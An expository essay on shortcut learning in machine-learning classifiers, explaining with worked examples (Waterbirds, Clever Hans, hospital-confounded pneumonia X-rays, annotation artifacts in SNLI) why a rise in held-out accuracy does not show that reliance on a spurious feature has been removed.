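# Does better held-out accuracy show that a hidden flaw was removed?

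## Hidden flaws, held-out tests and what "removed" can mean

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as "pneumonia" to a chest X-ray, after a training algorithm has adjusted its parameters to fit a collection of labelled examples. It can assign the right labels by relying on features that have little to do with what the labels describe. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to pick up signs of the hospital, such as a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could make reasonably good guesses from these signs while using little information about the lungs.

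Developers who suspect a flaw of this kind usually try to repair it. They may rebalance the data, alter the training procedure or edit the model itself, and any such change is called debiasing. Then they measure accuracy on examples that they kept out of training. A rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the flaw is gone, even if the flaw caused errors and the model now makes fewer. That conclusion also depends on which examples the developers tested on and what they mean by "gone".

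### How a held-out test is made

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the model to the training set and use the validation set to make choices about training, such as how long to run it and which candidate model to keep. They keep the test set aside until the end, and the model's held-out accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right. This split mainly guards against memorisation, because a model that had only stored its training examples would do badly on new ones.

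The data is usually divided at random. If every example has the same chance of landing in each part, all three parts follow the same distribution, which is what statisticians want when they estimate how a model will do on more data of the same kind. But a random split preserves misleading correlations along with useful ones. Suppose that 95% of the cow photographs in a collection show grass. Then about 95% of the cow photographs in the test set will show grass too, and a model that detects grass will appear to detect cows. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that the problem starts before the final test, because the validation set often has the same correlations. The grass detector therefore also looks good while the developers are still choosing between models.

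Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. All three rules succeed on a test set with the same layout, so no number of further images from that source would show which one the network had learned. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had relied on location.

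### Birds on land and water

The standard example in this literature is Waterbirds, a collection of composite pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

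The background here is a spurious feature, which is a property of the input that correlates with the label in this data but is not what the task is about. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, such as "water behind the bird, therefore a waterbird". A picture is an aligned example if its background points to the right label and a conflicting example if it points to the wrong one. A group is all the examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups.

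| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 (aligned) | 184 (conflicting) |
| Waterbird | 56 (conflicting) | 1,057 (aligned) |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists these counts but matches them to the wrong groups. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who identify the 56 images as waterbirds on land.

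A standard image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on these pictures reached 97.3% average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy in the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. They could measure the second figure only because they built validation and test sets in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. A random split would have left too few waterbirds on land for a reliable estimate. For the average, they weighted each group by its share of the training set, so 97.3% is roughly what an ordinary held-out test would have given, and it doesn't reveal the low accuracy in the worst group.

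A model trained on data with a spurious feature does not necessarily use that feature as a shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, separates the attributes that correlate with a label in the training data from the possibly smaller set that the trained model exploits. Developers can find candidate shortcuts in the data, but only the model's behaviour can show whether it uses them.

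Nothing in the 4,795 training images marks the background as the feature to ignore. Which feature is spurious depends on the task. In their survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) call a correlation spurious if it links the label to any feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. They note that if the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird spurious. Kirichenko and colleagues ran nearly that experiment, training a network to name the background in the same kind of composite picture. The birds now reduced the network's accuracy. With a 95% correlation in training, its worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 93.1% on the same backgrounds with the birds removed.

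The strength of a correlation does not determine whether it is spurious either. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious. This seems right, because the background would not be part of the bird even if every waterbird in the collection were shown on water.

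Researchers use several standards for calling a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers. They found 126 that fault a correlation because it fails to generalise, 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, 80 because it does harm and 53 because a human would not use it, with some papers counted more than once. Only 12 relied on a causal definition. They conclude that spuriousness is "rarely a property of the data itself". If a bird classifier will only see birds in their usual habitats, for example, its use of the background is harmless by the standard of generalisation but a defect by the standard of relevance. Two teams could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a flaw remains.

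### Right answers for the wrong reason

An early example of the problem is Hans, a horse that a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. Oskar Pfungst tested him under controlled conditions and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911). When asked to tap a number shown on a card, Hans was right in 98% of trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8% if nobody present did. In trials with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. Hans was responding to a slight, involuntary upward jerk of the questioner's head when the taps reached the right count.

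New questions had never exposed this, because the people who asked them usually knew the answers. The exhibitions resembled a held-out test in which the items were new but the old cue was still present. Pfungst used what this literature would call a shifted test, one whose data differ from the earlier data in a known way, by having people ask questions they did not know the answers to.

Machine-learning researchers use the horse's name for models that are right for the wrong reason, usually citing Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The best-known example is an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

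Researchers study much the same problem under other names. Work on shortcut learning concentrates on the decision rule, while work on group robustness concentrates on the groups in which the rule fails and on training methods that raise accuracy there. Simplicity bias is a proposed explanation, that networks tend to rely on features that are easy to fit. Delzer and Bender complain that researchers mostly cite work from their own community. This division matters here because the communities tend to measure different things, and so may mean different things when they report a success.

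### Three claims in one word

A developer who says that a repair "removed" the bird classifier's background flaw could be making any of three claims.

- **Errors:** on some particular test, the model no longer makes the mistakes that the background used to cause.
- **Reliance:** the model's output no longer depends on the background. Changing the background, with all else held fixed, leaves the output as it was.
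- **Encoding:** the model's activations, the numbers that it computes on the way from input to output, no longer carry information about the background. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations.

A good test score does not establish that a model has stopped relying on a flawed feature. If a test contains only aligned examples, a model that uses only the background makes no errors. Kirichenko and colleagues provide a less contrived case, in which they tested networks on birds against a uniform grey background. A network trained on the usual 95% mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. For a network that had seen no conflicting examples in training, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. On the grey pictures alone, both networks appeared nearly as good as one trained on grey backgrounds from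 the start, which scored 95.5%. They scored higher on these pictures because the test had removed the feature they relied on, not because the networks had been repaired.

Balanced backgrounds do not fully close this gap. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for each class is close to a sum of one part from the bird and one from the background. In an invented example, a positive total means "waterbird", a clear picture of a duck adds 3, a water background adds 2, and a land background subtracts 2. The duck scores 5 on water and 1 on land, so the model labels it correctly both times. A test made up of such clear pictures would record no errors, even though the background shifts the score by 4 points. If a duck half hidden by reeds adds only 1, it would score −1 on land, and the model would label it a landbird. The model relies on the background equally for both ducks, but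 this causes an error only for the partly hidden one.

The literature does not always distinguish reliance on a cue from errors. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the group framework to AI agents that choose between a web search and a Python interpreter. In training, a formatting cue accompanied the factual questions, which usually called for search. When the researchers added the same cue to a mathematics problem, the agent searched the web. This is direct evidence of reliance, because only the cue had changed. But the paper's formal measure of reliance only measures errors. It is the gap between the model's risk (its expected loss) in the worst group and its average risk.

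A network that stops relying on a feature may also still encode it, as a repair of the bird classifier shows. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small set of pictures in which all four groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The last layer only weighs the features that the earlier layers compute. Those earlier layers did not change, so any given picture sent the same activations to the last layer before and after the repair. The activations must still carry information about the background, because the old last layer could not have responded to the background without it.

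The 92.9% figure does not prove that reliance on the background fell to zero, but the logical point does not require that. If one direction in the activations records the background and another records the bird, a last layer that gives the background direction a weight of zero will produce outputs that do not depend on the background, even though the activations still record it. *Complexity Matters* (2024) similarly describes last-layer retraining as reducing reliance on the part of the network that computes the spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that the features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from methods designed for group robustness. This suggests that much successful debiasing changes how a model weighs its features and leaves the features themselves largely in place. That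 may be acceptable for a bird classifier, but the flaw could return if someone later retrained the last layer on skewed data.

The same repair lowered average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in the training set, from 98.1% to 94.2%, so a developer who judged it by held-out accuracy alone would have rejected it. The background is a useful clue in pictures that mostly pair waterbirds with water, and a model that relies on it less gets fewer of them right.

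## Why accuracy can rise while the flaw stays

The repair of the bird classifier weakened its shortcut but lowered its held-out accuracy. The opposite case is more likely to mislead. A developer changes something, held-out accuracy rises, and the developer concludes that the shortcut is gone. That conclusion needs two assumptions:

- The shortcut costs accuracy on this test, so a model without it would score higher.
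- The repair changed nothing else that affects accuracy, so only the loss of the shortcut can explain the rise.

A rise in held-out accuracy shows that a model relies less on a shortcut only if the shortcut was lowering that accuracy and the repair changed nothing else that affects it. These assumptions often fail. A shortcut can produce more right answers than wrong ones on ordinary held-out data, and most repairs involve retraining, which changes many things at once. Even if both assumptions hold, the model may still use the shortcut. If the shortcut was lowering accuracy by ten points and accuracy rose by two, most of the problem may remain.

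### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Held-out accuracy is an average over groups, in which each group counts in proportion to its size:

overall accuracy = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of the test set × the accuracy in that group)

In an invented test set, 95% of the examples are aligned and 5% are conflicting. Model A relies on the background, model B relies on it more heavily, and model C ignores it.

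| Model | Aligned examples | Conflicting examples | Overall, with 5% conflicting | Overall, with 50% conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 20% | 93.15% | 58.5% |
| B | 99.5% | 15% | 95.3% | 57.3% |
| C | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Replacing A with B raises accuracy by about two points, although B is the more flawed model. B's 2.5-point gain on aligned examples adds almost 2.4 points to the total, while its 5-point loss on conflicting examples subtracts only a quarter of a point. Replacing A with C lowers accuracy because C's 72-point gain on conflicting examples adds only 3.6 points to the total, while its 5-point loss on aligned examples subtracts 4.75.

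With this mix, one point of accuracy on the aligned examples raises the overall score as much as 19 points on the conflicting ones. The ranking therefore depends on the test set as well as on the models. C overtakes A once conflicting examples make up more than about 6.5% of the test, and it overtakes B at about 8.9%. C would be far ahead on worst-group accuracy with either mix.

### When the shortcut is the best rule

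It might seem that model C just needs more training. Sometimes, though, no model that ignores the background can match one that uses it.

Suppose landbirds and waterbirds are equally common and each picture offers two cues. The bird's visible shape points to the right label in 90% of pictures, because some birds are blurred or half hidden. The background points to the right label in 95%. Within each kind of bird, errors in the two cues are independent. Out of 1,000 pictures, both cues are right in 855 and both are wrong in 5. Only the shape is right in 45, and only the background is right in 95.

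When the cues agree, a classifier gains no accuracy by going against them. They disagree in 140 pictures, and the background is right in about two-thirds of those. The best possible rule is therefore to follow the background every time, which gives 95% accuracy. Giving up this shortcut and using shape alone lowers accuracy to 90%.

Now suppose that the developers get better at reading shapes, so that the shape cue is right in 94% of pictures. The cues now disagree in 104 pictures, and the background is right in 57 of them. Following the background is still the best rule, so the best achievable accuracy stays at 95% even though the developers have improved at recognising birds. If they also stopped the classifier from using the background, it would score 94%, lower than the flawed version.

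The shortcut hurts accuracy when the correlation changes. If the background now indicates the wrong label in 95% of pictures, the accuracy of the classifier that relies on it drops from 95% to 5%, while the accuracy of the classifier that relies on shape doesn't change.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analyse a formal version of this problem based on Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits tinted red or green so that colour correlates with the label. In their main example, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, while its colour agrees 90% of the time in one training source and 80% in the other. The predictor with the lowest average loss always chooses the label associated with the colour. When they reverse the correlation so that colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, this predictor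 is wrong 90% of the time.

Trained networks behave similarly. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the paper that introduced Colored MNIST, an ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% on the training sources and 17.1% when the link between colour and label was reversed. An ideal model that ignored colour would score 75% on both. A developer who compared the two on data from the training sources would therefore choose the network that relies on colour.

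Accuracy can also stay the same while reliance on a misleading cue grows. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, shape is the stronger cue and agrees with the label 90% of the time. They compare ordinary training with a simplified form of invariant risk minimization, a debiasing method that looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across sources. The two resulting predictors give identical answers and are right 90% of the time, whatever happens to the colours. But their scores, which run from about −1 to 1, differ. With the shape held fixed, a change of colour moves the ordinary predictor's score from 0.94 to 0.45 and the debiased predictor's from 0.96 to 0.29. The debiasing method made the predictor more sensitive to colour without changing its accuracy.

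The same conflict arises in medicine. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The surgeons may have known things that the photographs don't show. If so, a model with the best possible held-out accuracy would have to use the ink, even though new patients would arrive without it.

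### Shortcuts that a model could do without

In many tasks the intended feature is enough to predict the label. A model that recognised ducks perfectly in clear photographs, for example, would gain nothing from using the water as well. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) treats this case separately from the one in which the shortcut improves the best predictor. It proves that ordinary training can produce linear models that depend more on the shortcut than on a feature that completely determines the label. The paper's explanation is that such training tends to separate the classes by the widest possible margin.

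A model can keep the flaw even when a few training examples conflict with it, because it can fit those examples one at a time. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, describes fully trained models that classify aligned examples by a shared rule and fit the others through configurations specific to each input. Training loss no longer distinguishes the two kinds of example at that stage, but predictions on the individually fitted ones flipped far more often when Kumar perturbed the inputs. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) connects a model's reliance on a spurious correlation to the number of conflicting examples. As the correlation approaches 100%, there are fewer of these examples, and the weights needed to fit them shrink relative to those needed to fit all the data.

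When the intended feature is sufficient, removing the shortcut can raise held-out accuracy, so the first assumption holds. But the possible gain is small. Model A gets 80% of the conflicting examples wrong, and these make up 5% of the test, so correcting all of them would add four percentage points. Better tuning could easily raise accuracy by that much while the shortcut remained.

Tuning can even strengthen a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies inputs with a core feature, such as a boat, and a spurious one, such as a blue background. The label depends only on the core feature, plus some noise. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replace the boat with an unrelated object, keep the background, and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Any remaining covariance must come from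 the background.

Bombari and Mondelli apply this measure to linear regression with a ridge penalty, a term that discourages large weights and that developers tune to improve predictions on new data. With no penalty and plenty of data, reliance is close to zero. As the penalty increases from zero, held-out error at first falls while reliance grows. They prove that, under some conditions on the data, the penalty with the lowest held-out error lies in the range where reliance is positive and still increasing. A developer who started with no penalty and tuned it on held-out data would therefore improve the model's score while making the flaw worse.

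The theorem covers linear models with normally distributed data and squared error, so it does not directly apply to an image classifier's accuracy. But Bombari and Mondelli saw the same pattern in an experiment with coloured digits. In small neural networks, they found substantial reliance even with almost no penalty.

### Removal that lowers accuracy

In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) show that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the feature adds no information and the labels contain no noise. They attribute the drop to how a model extrapolates beyond its training data.

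In the paper's smallest example, an input has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and the correct output is 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the correct output is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learning algorithm picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

Without s, the algorithm puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂, because the training example contains no information about z₂. The sum of the squared weights is 4. With s, it puts a weight of 1 on both z₁ and s, which lowers the sum to 2. On new inputs, the model with s predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂, so its effective weight on z₂ is α. The true weight is 2. Removing the spurious feature s therefore makes predictions worse if α is 1.5 and better if α is −3.

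Khani and Liang also trained networks on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings, which they supplied as a separate input. Removing this input lowered average accuracy by one point. The last column below shows the weighted sum calculated from their figures.

| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it | Effect on the average, in points |
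|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (aligned) | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | −1.8 |
| Both (aligned) | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | −1.7 |
| Earrings only (conflicting) | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | +0.9 |
| Lipstick only (conflicting) | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | +1.6 |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | −1.0 |

People wearing only earrings had the largest change of any group, a gain of almost 26 points, but this added less than one point to the average. The experiment removed the supplied feature but not every trace of it, because the photographs could still show earrings.

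A second experiment used pairs of handwritten digits that belonged to the same class about 90% of the time. The model had to name the left digit and received the right digit's label as an input. Removing that label lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1% but raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 53.4% to 64.1%. Khani and Liang then counted a prediction as correct only if it stayed correct for every possible value of the label. The original model's accuracy fell to 47.3% by this standard. The repaired model no longer received the label, so its accuracy stayed at 92.1%.

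Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can raise or lower a model's error, depending on the other features. This holds even when the dataset is balanced, so that the spurious feature and the label are statistically independent in both training and test data. Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. In CelebA, a model became somewhat more sensitive to earrings after hair colour was removed from its inputs.

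A model can stop using a spurious input and keep nearly the same held-out accuracy, so a fall in accuracy is not a sign of success. The gap between the two digit models narrowed as Khani and Liang added training data. They could also close it by having the original model label 50,000 unlabelled examples, then training a new model on these without the spurious input. The new model matched the original's 92.7% on the digits and reached 83.2% on CelebA, compared with the original's 83.5%.

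### What else the repair changed

The assumption that a repair changed nothing else can fail even on a test that penalises the shortcut. Models that answer questions about images often guess from the wording of the question. Researchers built the VQA-CP dataset to expose this by giving the training and test sets different distributions of answers. Two repairs, HINT and SCR, trained models to be more sensitive to the parts of each image that people had marked as relevant. Accuracy rose by eight to ten points, which seemed to show that the models had begun to use the images properly.

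In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether two such methods, HINT and SCR, need relevant image regions to improve accuracy. They repeated the training with irrelevant regions and then with random ones. The baseline model scored 40.1%. HINT scored 48.2% with relevant regions, 48.0% with irrelevant ones and 48.1% with random ones, while SCR scored between 49.1% and 49.2% in every version. A penalty that pushed all answer scores towards zero, and used no information about image regions, reached 48.9% when they applied it to just 1% of the data.

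Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the repairs worked by making the models fit the training data less closely. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. On a related dataset whose answer distribution did not change between training and test, each repair lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. The models may well have relied less on the wording of the questions, but the rise in held-out accuracy does not support the claim that they learned to rely on the relevant image regions. Even after HINT training with the relevant regions, only about 30% of the correct answers depended most on a region that people had ranked among the three most relevant.

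Better tuning can also raise accuracy. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared methods designed to help models perform well on new data sources, using seven datasets and the same experimental conditions. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, performed as well as the best of these methods. When a specialised method beats a carelessly tuned baseline, the difference may therefore come from the tuning.

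Choosing among many versions of a repair adds a further bias, because the version with the best validation score got that score partly by luck. Delzer and Bender found that repaired models' validation scores were substantially higher than their test scores. On a CelebA hair-colour task, choosing by validation score also led to the wrong setting. Some groups had only two validation examples, so a long search could find a model that got both right by chance.

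### Equal scores, different models

Retraining can change how much a model relies on a shortcut, even when the developers change nothing on purpose. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out accuracy. The model it returns may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

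In a simple model of an epidemic, infections initially grow at a rate that depends on the rate of spread minus the rate of recovery. Fast spread with quick recovery can therefore produce the same early curve as slower spread with slow recovery. Both versions fit the first weeks of data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. Measuring the fit more precisely would not distinguish them, because the early data reflect only the difference between the two rates.

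D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test set was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged images.

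Their language experiments bear more directly on shortcuts. They trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Ordinary test accuracy ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%. They also tested the models on HANS, which is designed to defeat the common shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share many words. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.07, which is close to none. In a separate task, rating how similar two sentences are, the correlation between each model's gender-occupation associations and US employment statistics ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 among models with similar test scores.

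Underspecification differs from the two-cue example, where using the shortcut improves accuracy and every well-trained model should use it. Under underspecification, some models with the best held-out accuracy use the shortcut and others don't, so developers can't use held-out accuracy to choose between them. Removing the shortcut therefore need not lower held-out accuracy. But if a repair is tested on only one retrained model, it may have worked only because of the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat a stress-test result as a fact about a particular trained model, and recommend testing several seeds to support any claim about a method.

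### When a rise counts as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the general condition. A rise in accuracy is evidence of removal only if it is more likely when the repair has removed the shortcut than when it hasn't. In odds form:

odds of removal after seeing a rise = odds of removal before × (probability of a rise if removed ÷ probability of a rise if not removed)

Suppose a developer thinks a repair has a 50% chance of having worked. On a test set that is 95% aligned, accuracy might rise only 10% of the time if the repair removed the flaw, but 50% of the time if it failed, because of retraining and tuning. With these invented figures, a rise lowers the probability of removal from 50% to about 17%. On a test set with many more conflicting examples, accuracy might rise 90% of the time after removal and 30% of the time after a failed repair, so a rise would increase the probability of removal to 75%.

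The level of accuracy can matter more than whether it rose. In the original two-cue example, a classifier that doesn't use the background can't score above 90%, except by luck on a small test. If a repair raises accuracy from 91% to 94%, the classifier must still be using the background, unless the repair also made it better at classifying birds by shape.

Across many benchmarks, models that score higher on data like their training data also score higher on shifted data, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. Even if this held everywhere, so that a rise on one test predicted a rise on the other, the rise would be little evidence that the flaw was removed. A model can get better at recognising birds, and so improve on both tests, while relying on the background as much as before.

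The pattern also has exceptions. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the reverse relationship in five of the six datasets they examined, including Waterbirds. Another of the five, Camelyon17, contains tissue slides from several hospitals and is used to test tumour detection. They took a pretrained network and retrained only its last layer, for one to ten passes through the data. Versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse on slides from a new hospital. When they pooled networks with different starting points and kept only those trained for ten passes, the relationship was no longer visible, which may explain why earlier studies missed it.

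Averaging over test examples can also hide a flaw. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,800 chest X-ray models on images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total. The researchers built this subset by searching for images that would make the correlation as low as possible, so its size does not measure how many patients a typical improvement would harm. But random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images showed only a weak one, so general difficulty does not explain the result. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining.

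Mislabelled training data can also reverse the relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the two rose together on coloured digits when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. The same reversal appeared in satellite images with noisy labels, but not when training stopped before the models had fitted the noise.

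## Test data that share the flaw, and test data that do not

How much a shortcut lowers test accuracy depends on the share of test examples that conflict with it. Developers rarely choose that share. It comes from the source of the data, such as the hospitals that supplied the scans or the people who wrote the sentences, and a random split gives the test set about the same share.

### Two hospital systems in one test

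The pneumonia network that picked up a metal token on the scan comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans, but in 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

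They scored each network by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | NIH test scans | Mount Sinai test scans | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
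| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Adding data from a second hospital is a common remedy for a model that depends too much on the first. Here, the network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on held-out scans from those sources, but it was no better than the single-source networks at ranking scans within either hospital system. Its higher score came from comparing scans across the two systems, where just knowing which hospital a scan came from helps.

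A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. About 91% of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the scans without pneumonia came from NIH. The rule therefore ranks a random pneumonia scan above a random scan without pneumonia about 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both scans come from the same hospital system. These count as ties, worth half a point each, which brings the total to about 0.86.

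The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore doesn't mean that the network got worse at detecting pneumonia in the lungs, since its Indiana score is close to its score within Mount Sinai. Training on both sources may have helped a little in Indiana, but with only 39 pneumonia cases there, the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885).

Zech and colleagues then varied the correlation between source and pneumonia. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both sources had that rate, the trained network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. With the opposite imbalance, the pooled score was 0.849 and the Indiana score was 0.683. The Indiana figures are again imprecise, but the rise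 on the pooled test is far too large to be due to chance.

Cropping out the metal token would not have solved the problem, because other parts of the scans also revealed the hospital system. A network trained to identify the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per scan were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

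Testing within one hospital does not avoid the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish emergency-department scans from inpatient scans because the two departments used different makes of scanner. Pneumonia was also more common among inpatients (41.1%) than among emergency patients (32.8%).

### What an outside test can miss

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers assembled training data by taking positive scans from one collection and negative scans from another, so the source of a scan almost determined its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). They reached an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out scans from the same collections, but less than 0.8 on scans from other hospitals.

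The lower score on the outside test showed that something was wrong, but it didn't identify the cause. The new patients might have been harder to diagnose, so DeGrave and colleagues had to examine which parts of the images affected the output. They found that the networks relied on features such as text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) also notes that COVID-19 models did much worse without visual cues such as hospital tags.

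DeGrave and colleagues also warned that a good score at a new hospital would not have shown that the networks were free of shortcuts, because a shortcut may work there too. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can identify many cases by detecting the tube. Because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the model could score well at many of them, yet it might miss the condition in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated.

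An outside test exposes a shortcut only if the correlation changes between the two places. A new address doesn't guarantee that.

### Answers without the question

The people who write a test set can also introduce a flaw. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, paid workers read photo captions and, for each one, wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

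Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got about 67% of SNLI right and about 53% of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, while guessing would get about a third. The workers who wrote the hypotheses habitually used words like "nobody" or "sleeping" in false sentences and vague words like "outdoors" in true ones. These habits shaped both the training and test sets.

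This result shows that a shortcut can partly solve the test, but not that any particular model uses it. Gururangan and colleagues also split the SNLI test into the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. Leading models of the time scored around 85% on the whole test and around 70% on the items the classifier got wrong. The gap is evidence that the models used the shortcut, although some of those items may also have been harder for other reasons.

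The problem has persisted in newer systems. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images and text. With the images removed at test time, text-only shortcuts still gave high accuracy on data from the training source but worked poorly on shifted tests. A training method designed to counter these shortcuts raised average accuracy across six shifted tests from 68.1% to 78.5%.

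*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes a similar effect in systems that locate objects in images. When the researchers strengthened the correlation between an object's colour and its category from 0.75 to 0.9, measured accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the truck score on an unbiased test set fell by 21%.

### Choosing models on flawed data

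A test set that breaks the correlation can reveal a flaw, but by then developers have used the validation set to choose a model. Delzer and Bender studied what happens when the validation set keeps the correlation and contains few examples that contradict it. This is likely in medicine, where data are scarce.

They used five image tasks, each with two classes and one spurious feature. For four of the tasks, they made two versions of the data with different distributions of the spurious feature. The version shown below had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the feature pointed to the right label in 98% of them. Each of the two groups where it pointed to the wrong label therefore had only eight training images and two validation images. The fifth task, Follicles, used an unmodified medical dataset of about 1,500 images with a weaker correlation.

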